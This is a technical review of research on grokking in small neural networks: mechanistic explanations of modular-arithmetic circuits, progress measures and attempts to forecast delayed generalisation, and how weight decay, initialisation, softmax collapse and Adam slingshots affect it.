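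An ablation can support the wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks, because 53 is prime and the group has no subgroups that form useful cosets. Yet replacing ReLU with the absolute value again lowered the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045, and reversing the sign of one input's contribution again reduced accuracy to zero. When Wu and colleagues turned the coset account into a proof for the permutation networks, the proof's lower bound on accuracy was 0% in every case.

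The coset account describes real patterns in the neurons, and the bound of zero does not refute it. There is no automatic way to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A short proof with a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound is only weak evidence against it. Ablations, by contrast, give stronger evidence against an explanation than for it.

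### Towards language models

For all of these proofs, researchers had to work out an explanation and a proof strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores whether learned features could replace part of this manual work. A crosscoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at several layers from one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the main experiment, a crosscoder with 1,536 features reconstructed activations at 17 points in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories.

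The proposed proof works through the model one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The new error comes partly from interactions between features, since applying ReLU to a sum of features is not generally the same as applying it to each one and adding the results. The paper's method keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%.

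The method still guarantees nothing about the whole model, and its bounds are informative only within a single MLP layer. Each later layer multiplies any error by K, so worst-case errors compound here too. The proof is also incomplete for attention and layer normalisation. Early measurements suggest that only a few pairs of features interact strongly in attention, so approximating it could take less computation.

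## What changes inside a network before the jump

Proofs and ablations usually describe a network at the end of training. To find out what happens earlier, while performance is still flat, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and take the same measurements on each one. They hope to find a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before performance jumps and is causally tied to the jump.

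### Hidden progress on sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, but the input doesn't show which k. The thirty-digit task of Pearce and colleagues is the same problem written with 1s and 0s. A partly correct guess at the positions gives no useful feedback, because the product over any wrong set matches the answer exactly half the time, even if only one position is wrong.

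Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on strings of up to 30 values, with up to four relevant positions, using fresh examples at every step. Nearly all the designs stayed at chance for a long time before their error fell quickly.

Three results suggest that gradient descent did not find the right positions by random search. A random search would sometimes finish early by chance, but in a million trials no run finished in far fewer steps than the median. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples. More neurons should speed up a random search by letting it try more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width they brought little further speed-up. The training times alone don't rule out a random search, since they grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, as would the time needed to try every set of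 k positions.

Gradient descent follows a faint signal present from the first step. In an example with five positions (n = 5), two of which matter (k = 2), a single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights at 1. With a simple loss that is lower when the output agrees with the answer, the average gradient raises the two relevant weights at a rate of 3/16 and lowers the other three at a rate of 1/16. The difference shrinks as n and k grow. A small batch then gives only a noisy estimate of it, and the network needs many steps to accumulate it.

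A simplified network shows how steady growth can produce a sudden jump. It divides the positions into k groups with one relevant position in each, takes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at 1, each weight w follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), so the weight takes 0.9 units of time to grow from 1 to 10 and only another 0.09 to reach 100. The irrelevant weights do not change on average, and until the relevant ones outgrow them, the network's output is little better than random guessing. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of at least 3, the share of training time during which the error is above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

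In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually while the loss and accuracy were still flat.

### A small subnetwork takes over

Sparse parity can produce grokking when the training set is fixed. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 strings of forty values, three of which mattered. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest set of neurons that still gave the same predictions, removing those with the smallest incoming weights first. This set shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. It ended at 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two, the sizes of two constructions that compute the product of three values.

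The neurons that ended up in the small set had weights of about average size until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly and those of the other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one. They think the growth probably caused the change in behaviour, but they did not intervene on it to check. Weight size would have given little warning of the jump in this case, since the two groups separated so late.

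The dense subnetwork does more than memorise, at least on modular addition. In a transformer trained on that task, test accuracy before the jump matched the share of test pairs whose reversed pair was in the training set, so the network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before the jump was close to zero.

### Restricted and excluded loss

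Nanda and colleagues could track their addition network more precisely because they already knew its algorithm. At each checkpoint they wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, then computed two losses:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after setting everything to zero except the constant term and the 20 terms that correspond to cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies and keeping everything else.

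Restricted loss is low if the addition circuit can do the task by itself, and excluded loss is low if the network can fit its training examples without that circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should raise the loss only slightly in a network that has just memorised.

The two measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

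| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises. The network is starting to rely on the addition circuit even for examples it had already memorised. This shift isn't visible in either training loss or test loss. The sum of the squared weights falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the shift.

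Test loss stays high during circuit formation because each answer's logit is the sum of a part computed by the circuit and a memorised part. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every other. The memorised part increases this lead on training pairs, but on an unseen pair it adds arbitrary amounts to all 113 answers, and the network fails if it adds over 5 points more to any wrong answer than to the right one. Restricted loss leaves out most of the memorised part, so it can fall earlier. Test loss drops once weight decay has removed enough of the memorised part, which the network no longer needs.

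### How gradual the jump is

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a circuit, followed by the removal of memorised components. The evidence for gradual strengthening over the thousands of epochs before the jump is good, since the size of each of the five cosines in the logits grows smoothly over training. The cleanup is less gradual and coincides with the jump. As it happens, the sum of squared weights falls sharply, the weights quickly become concentrated on a few frequencies, and the restricted loss curve bends.

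The measures can also be computed only after training, because Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network, and another run would use different ones. They describe a version that avoids this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. Its curves look broadly similar, but it still requires knowing that the network adds numbers with waves. It also doesn't show when the jump will happen. All five of their runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, and the researchers say they have no general way to predict the timing.

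In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that progress measures lack a theory of why they work. They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It tracks test loss almost exactly, so it describes the jump well but is little help in predicting it. It is also hard to interpret, because the distance falls whenever weight decay shrinks the embeddings, even if their arrangement stays the same.

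### Inside a loss plateau

Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers, and it had no memorised answers to clean up. During its plateau, its outputs became repetitive, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one. The network's final vectors at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The exception was the first position, which the network already got right.

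Meanwhile, attention was improving. Each output should draw only on the one or two numbers it depends on, so Gopalani and Hu measured

attention progress = attention to the right positions / total attention

This rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

Multiplying attention by ten at the right positions from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged it. In another experiment, the plateau disappeared when a new network was given the finished network's embeddings and the weights that determine where it attends, and the rest was trained from scratch. Supplying the finished MLP, or the embeddings without the attention weights, did not have this effect.

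This is stronger causal evidence than a curve that merely rises before the jump. But Gopalani and Hu do not know why attention takes so long to learn, and their measure requires knowing the right attention pattern in advance. Researchers can detect repetitive outputs and near-parallel vectors without knowing that pattern, and both also appear early in the training of Pythia, an open language model.

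### Measures that do not depend on the algorithm

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into an encoder and a readout. The readout is the final layer of weights, which produces the logits, and the encoder is everything before it. They group the encoder's output vectors by correct answer and project them onto a random subspace. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the encoder separates the answers more robustly.

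The experiments covered modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. Measured on training inputs, 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with only 5% to 50% on test inputs. The encoder therefore improves before the jump, though in some cases only slightly for unseen inputs. Over the same period, updates to the readout favoured the training examples. This bias faded as the networks generalised and was much smaller in networks that did not grok.

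Chou and colleagues used the same measures to study grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had produced it by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the encoder got worse before test accuracy rose. The network ended at about 80% accuracy, while a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With standard training, the delay disappeared. Similar accuracy curves can therefore come from very different internal changes.

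Another measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Its local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the region of good weights around a solution shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to

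ε^λ

For a single weight x with loss x², the region where the loss is below ε has a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss x⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, so the solution is in effect simpler.

According to Barez and colleagues, estimates of the coefficient in transformers change at the same points in training as known developmental events. Researchers have used a version for individual attention heads to distinguish types of head and to find a previously unknown circuit. But estimating the coefficient takes a lot of computation. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) tried a less computationally demanding measure, how much the heads differ in the spread of their attention. Its correlation with the coefficient was 0.46 across eleven checkpoints, too few to rule out a correlation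 of zero.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures whether the order of training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, while another copy uses the batches in reverse order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two copies' final weights, divided by the product of the two step sizes. It rose before the jump in all 15 runs that grokked on a bracket-counting task, and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on translating commands into actions. Changes to training that increased the defect sped up grokking on both tasks, but not on modular arithmetic.

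At slow learning rates, the defect rose near the very start of training, with 90–97% of the steps before the jump still to go. A signal that early is little help in predicting when the jump will come unless a reliable formula connects the two. For the command task, Xu fits the lead time as 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. When T exceeds about 39,000, this formula gives a lead time longer than T itself, which is impossible, so it fails for the slowest run, which took about 115,000 steps.

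### Forecasting a jump in advance

To forecast the jump, a measure must rise before it and must not give the same signal in runs where no jump comes. Researchers must also fix the forecasting rule before they see the outcome. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all the evidence as retrospective, and say that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition. *ILDR* (2026) raises a similar problem with weight size, a popular signal that it says usually changes at or after the jump. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both false alarms and lead times, but its test set contains only five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

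The best evidence that a jump can be forecast concerns induction heads. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different random starts. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A previous-token head, which the induction head needs, formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs gained the ability. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

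Howe then predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head, and tested this on new runs. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language, and there were no false alarms in six runs where induction could not develop. The fixed interval failed when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size. A proportional rule, that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the previous-token head appears, held in all five runs of a further blind test.

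The warning's reliability also depends on what else the network has to learn. In a language where the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, previous-token heads formed even in networks that could not develop induction, and the original rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those networks. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying.

Grokking was harder to forecast. Howe got a median of 10,400 steps' warning on MNIST, but used the kind of setup that Chou and colleagues consider misleading. On the algorithmic tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5% or less. Some networks trained on these tasks formed the right internal structure but never generalised, and they showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to generalise.

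## Training conditions that cause or remove grokking

Researchers can produce grokking more reliably than they can predict it. They can lengthen, shorten or remove the delay before a network generalises by changing the amount of training data, the weight decay, the size of the initial weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) or the numerical precision of the calculation. Researchers proposed an explanation of grokking alongside most of these experiments, but the explanations only partly agree.

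### Circuit efficiency

After a network has fitted its training examples perfectly, it is not obvious why further training should change it much. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

where α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, because the network becomes more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the second term. Training settles where the two effects balance.

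A network may contain a memorising circuit and a general one that both give the right answers on the training set. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other lowers the total loss, even though training accuracy cannot improve. If the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly, the network memorises first and generalises later.

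They tested this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength. When the general table needed half as much weight as the memorising one and grew more slowly at first, test loss fell late, as in grokking. Test loss never fell when the general table needed twice as much weight, and fell immediately when both tables grew at the same speed.

The general circuit's advantage depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store another answer for each new example, so it needs more weight to keep its logits the same size, whereas a circuit that adds the numbers already gets the new example right without more weight. With only a few examples, memorising should take less weight. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and grokking should occur only above it.

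Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights must be to produce given logits in memorising and general networks, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large datasets and kept those whose logits came almost entirely from the waves of the addition algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights for the same logits, while the general ones did not. In both kinds of network, the weight size needed varied a lot between random seeds.

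### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the account is right, a network that has grokked should stop generalising if it is trained further on too few examples, because memorising is then more efficient again. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, using ten seeds at each of seven sizes. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero for the smallest subsets. A sharp boundary separated the subset sizes that preserved this accuracy from those that destroyed it.

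Neural networks often forget old material when they train on something new, but here the researchers only removed examples. The account also predicts that the boundary does not depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, as predicted. Most of the nine other tasks the researchers tried gave similar results.

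Close to the critical dataset size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of the two and only middling test accuracy. To look for this "semi-grokking", Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, using ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six rose late to partial accuracy and stayed at that level until training ended. Others plateaued there only temporarily. One network with 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%.

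Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. Semi-grokking was rare, and the theory did not require it, since training could also have settled on one circuit or the other. The critical size also varied. One semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, but ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. They also do not know why the general circuit develops more slowly, although the delay depends on it.

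### Large initial weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the weights, which they measure by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks while holding the norm fixed at various values. Training loss was low at every norm above a certain point, but test loss was low only in a middle range. A network that starts above this range can fit its training examples without getting any closer to it. After that, the gradient is almost zero and weight decay has to do the rest. It shrinks the norm exponentially:

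w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt)

where w₀ is the initial norm and γ the strength of weight decay. Reaching a norm of w_c takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. This held over roughly two orders of magnitude in a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues.

Large initial weights and small training sets also delayed generalisation on ordinary data, including the MNIST digits. A film-review classifier with initial weights six times the standard size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but only began to generalise at around step 1,000. Generalisation improved less sharply than on arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark nearly eliminated grokking in the addition transformer by starting its weights at 0.8 times their usual norm and holding the norm there.

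Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue that arithmetic produces grokking with standard initial weights, while MNIST does not, because arithmetic depends far more on how the network represents its inputs. If the embeddings of p numbers are random, the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate pairs, compared with on the order of p cases if the embeddings are well organised. Weights of a suitable size for random embeddings are therefore too large for organised ones. MNIST networks don't have this problem because the raw pixels of a digit are already a good representation.

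### From lazy training to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large initial weights matter only because they change how the network learns. If the weights are large, very small changes to them can be enough to fit the training data. The network's output then stays close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

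where x is the input, w₀ now stands for the full list of initial weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) describes how the output responds to a small change in each of them. In this "lazy" regime the network only recombines the features it happened to have at the start. In the "rich" regime it forms new features that suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data lazily and learns features later.

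In their main example, the correct output is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. To generalise, a lazy network needs a number of examples that grows as D², while one that learns features needs a number that grows only as D. Between these amounts, the lazy solution fits the training set but fails on new data, and the network can still generalise later by learning features. The network generalises without delay if it has enough examples for the lazy solution to work on new data, and never generalises if it has too few even for feature learning.

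The network in this example grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, even as its weight norm rose. A small network trained on modular arithmetic did the same, so grokking does not always require the weights to shrink. Kumar and colleagues also multiplied the networks' outputs by a constant, since a larger constant makes training lazier. Larger constants lengthened the delay before generalization, and small ones removed it. Changing this constant alone also eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

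*Position* (2025) lists other ways to avoid the lazy regime, such as scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs, and describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. Mathematical work also supports the two stages. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves, for several setups with large initial weights and small weight decay, that training first leads to an overfitted solution and then corrects it sharply. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the fast lazy fit and the slower phase that follows, and notes that the change tends to come later and less sharply without weight decay.

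The efficiency account does not explain why a general solution might arrive late. Lazy training does, but it does not explain ungrokking, where the network loses the right features after learning them.

### Softmax collapse

Without weight decay, networks trained with cross-entropy on small arithmetic datasets usually fail to generalise. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace this to rounding errors. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When the correct logit is more than about 16 above every other, rounding removes the other terms from the sum. The correct answer then gets a probability of exactly one, and the loss and the gradient for that answer become zero. Prieto and colleagues call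 this softmax collapse.

The networks had two hidden layers and were trained to add modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs in the training set, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. Generalisation stopped later when the softmax used 64-bit numbers and earlier when it used 16-bit numbers. Setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

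To prevent collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that changes far more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change and no weight decay, networks grokked on three standard tasks, while their weight norms increased substantially.

The logits become so large because, once all the training answers are right, multiplying every logit by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In many networks, scaling up the weights does exactly this. Prieto and colleagues found that updates to the output layer pointed almost entirely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. They therefore designed an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the current weights w:

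g − (w·g / w·w) w

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On this view, weight decay helps because it keeps shrinking the weights along the direction in which they would otherwise grow.

The input format also affects grokking. Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which makes the examples harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay, so the delay is not inherent to modular addition.

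### Slingshots

Many of these experiments use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant, ε. If the gradients stay tiny for a long time, Adam magnifies them. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. The model fitted the training set by around step 300, but test accuracy only began to improve after 100,000 steps. In the meantime, the output layer's weights went through repeated cycles in which they grew fast, the training loss spiked, and they levelled off.

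Thilak and colleagues call each of these cycles a slingshot. Without weight decay, they saw grokking almost only when slingshots began. Raising ε, which limits how much Adam can magnify a gradient, removed both slingshots and grokking. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the network showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps. But they saw no slingshots with plain gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with it, so slingshots cannot explain every case of grokking.

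*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that softmax collapse causes slingshots. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for an example's logits add up to zero, because the push towards the correct answer balances the push away from the others. Collapse removes the first push but leaves a trace of the second, so the output weights for all the answers drift in the same direction. This drift enlarges the vectors that feed the output layer, which speeds up the drift. Eventually the lead of some correct logits falls below the rounding threshold, and their gradients suddenly return. Because Adam has adapted to almost no gradient, it takes a step about 50 times as large as the one before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

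Two interventions support this explanation. The spikes disappeared when Liu, Cao and colleagues computed only the loss with 64-bit numbers, and also when they forced the gradients to sum to zero. On modular division, each spike coincided with a jump in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. The researchers suggest that the spikes move the network away from its current solution and let training resume from a different point. If so, rounding errors can both stop learning and, with Adam, restart it. The timing alone does not show that the spikes cause the improvement.

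### Is weight decay necessary?

Grokking can occur without weight decay. It did in Power and colleagues' best-known run, and in networks trained by Kumar, Thilak, Prieto and their respective colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent also tends towards efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets smaller.

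In practice, that preference may be far too weak. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that grokking with cross-entropy, plain gradient descent and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Kumar and colleagues' counterexamples instead use squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so the network can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in such settings. For a standard transformer on a small dataset, weight decay therefore seems close to necessary unless slingshots occur or the researcher changes the softmax or the optimiser. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

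The amount of weight decay also matters. From 210 runs on addition modulo 97, Verma estimated that the boundary between memorising and grokking was at a weight decay of about 0.016. This estimate applies to a fixed length of training, so some networks below the boundary might have grokked with more time. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to grok from 1,090 epochs to 83. This 13-fold reduction is somewhat smaller than the rule in *Omnigrok* predicts for a 20-fold increase in weight decay. At a weight decay of 10, training failed and all the attention heads had identical patterns. Verma also trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, and 4 of them lost their accuracy after generalising.

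### Grokking as a rate over many runs

Much of the evidence on grokking comes from individual training runs, but Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often it occurs in a transformer with 11,856 weights. Each run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined how the data was split and the order of the examples. Ootani counted a run as grokking if its accuracy on held-out examples ever reached 70%. On addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0.

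Ootani then repeated runs with the same seed and changed only the rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how many processor threads they use, and a different order gives slightly different rounding errors. Switching from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Of these, 28 networks gained the ability to generalise and 21 lost it, so the number that generalised rose only slightly, from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the number that generalised only went from 86 to 85. Unlike softmax collapse, these errors did not consistently push networks towards or away from generalising.

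With one seed, either switch could have seemed to cause or prevent grokking. Ootani saw apparent effects of both the thread count and the graphics processor in early runs, but they vanished in paired comparisons across many seeds. Even ten seeds leave an uncertainty of roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so small differences between training conditions take many paired runs to detect, while a change from 90% to zero can be detected with fewer.

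These rates mostly measure whether a network generalised, not how long it took. In the runs whose training curves Ootani shows, memorisation came only slightly before generalisation, so they are mild cases of grokking at best. It is also unknown whether such small rounding differences matter in larger networks.

Running more seeds doesn't help if the training conditions are wrong. On the task (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, all ten networks failed when Ootani trained them on about 8% of the possible inputs. With 20% of the inputs, four of ten succeeded, and with 30% all ten did. The networks were therefore large enough to learn the task, although the failures at 8% had suggested otherwise.

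## Theory of learning in one-hidden-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer, researchers can partly prove why training produces sine and cosine waves. Changing the training conditions shows when a network generalises, but not why it learns these waves. Most of the proofs use neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, because squaring makes multiplication easier. Below, x and y are the two inputs, c is a possible answer and p is the modulus. Frequency k again corresponds to an angle of w = 2πk/p per step.

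### A solution written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that make such a network add. There is no embedding table, so each neuron has one weight for every value of x, one for every value of y and one for every answer. Gromov gives each neuron a single frequency and two random phases, φ and φ′:

weight for x: cos(wx + φ)

weight for y: cos(wy + φ′)

weight for answer c: cos(wc + φ + φ′)

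The neuron adds the first two weights, squares the sum and multiplies it by the third. The result expands into a sum of several waves, one of which is ½cos(w(x + y − c)). The phases drop out of this wave because the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. The other waves keep random phases, so they largely cancel across many neurons. This leaves the same cosine that the transformer uses to score its answers.

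A wider network of this kind has more copies of each frequency with different phases, which improves the cancellation. It has no more features than a narrow one, since there are only (p − 1)/2 frequencies when p is odd.

Gromov also trained these networks with squared error and plain gradient descent on about half of the pairs. They grokked without weight decay, and their output phases were close to the sum of the input phases. The match was closer with a version of Adam with weight decay. Trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the hand-built one, because trained phases cancel better than random ones.

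The same construction solves any task of the form f(x) + g(y), such as x² + y², if f(x) and g(y) replace x and y in the weights. It reaches only about 50% accuracy on (x + y)², because two different sums usually have the same square, so the network cannot match each answer label to a single sum. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but later work used the discrete logarithm to derive one for non-zero numbers. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the hand-built weights to sums of more than two numbers. A network with 5,000 neurons, trained on half of all sums of four numbers modulo 11, grokked and learned similar periodic weights.

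### Margin maximisation

Hand-built wave weights fit every pair, but so do other weights that don't concentrate on single frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training should produce the waves instead.

For one pair of inputs, the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest wrong logit. The margin of the whole network is the smallest margin over all pairs. Any network that gets every answer right can increase its margin by scaling up its weights, so networks are compared by their normalised margin, which is the margin after scaling the weights to a total size of one. An earlier theorem shows that if the training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights, the normalised margin of the networks with the lowest loss approaches the largest possible value as the penalty becomes very small.

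Morwani and colleagues prove that in a network with the largest margin, each neuron has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases, as in Gromov's construction. They also prove that every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The first part of the proof considers how much a neuron adds to the correct answer's average lead over the wrong ones. At each frequency, this depends on the product of the sizes of three waves, one each in the weights for x, for y and for the answers. The sum of the squares of all these sizes has a fixed limit. If the neuron splits this total evenly between two frequencies instead of using one, each size shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83. The two products then add up to only 71% of the product for a single frequency.

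The network uses every frequency because the margin depends only on the strongest wrong answer. For a given average lead, the margin is largest when all the wrong answers tie, which happens only when all the frequencies contribute, as in the table for modulus 7.

The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input, and training on all p² pairs. It also requires an unusual penalty based on the cube of the norm of each neuron's weights. The neuron's output grows with the same cube, so the penalty favours neither a few large neurons nor many small ones. Ordinary weight decay uses squares and would favour a few large neurons.

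When Morwani and colleagues trained networks under these conditions, the margins approached the predicted maximum and almost all of each neuron's input weights lay at one frequency. In a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay to add modulo 71, the share at the main frequency was typically about 90%. The theorem therefore seems to describe the neurons fairly well even in a network that doesn't meet its conditions.

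The claim that every frequency appears is less general. McCracken and colleagues also found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the frequencies, but transformers use only a handful. Morwani and colleagues similarly prove that every representation except the trivial one appears for permutations of up to five objects. However, the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on the same task learned only some of these representations. The theorem also describes only the best possible network and does not show that gradient descent will find it.

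### Competition between frequencies

He et al. study how training reaches this solution. In their main experiment, a network with 512 ReLU neurons learned addition modulo 23 from all 529 input pairs. Each neuron used the same weights for x and y, so it had a single input phase, φ. Training brought its output phase, ψ, to 2φ.

A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies in different amounts. To work out how these frequencies develop during training, He and colleagues assume neurons that square their input, training on all pairs and very small starting weights. With such small weights, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. At this stage, each neuron develops independently of the others, and the frequencies within a neuron develop independently of each other. Lowering the cross-entropy is also nearly the same as raising the average lead from the margin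 proof.

For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its size in the input weights, β its size in the output weights and D = 2φ − ψ the phase mismatch. They change approximately as

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

Under the third equation, the mismatch D moves towards zero, and under the first two, the frequency grows fastest when D is zero. A frequency that starts more than a quarter turn out of phase shrinks at first. The phases align early; if α and β start equal, sin D falls to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time β doubles.

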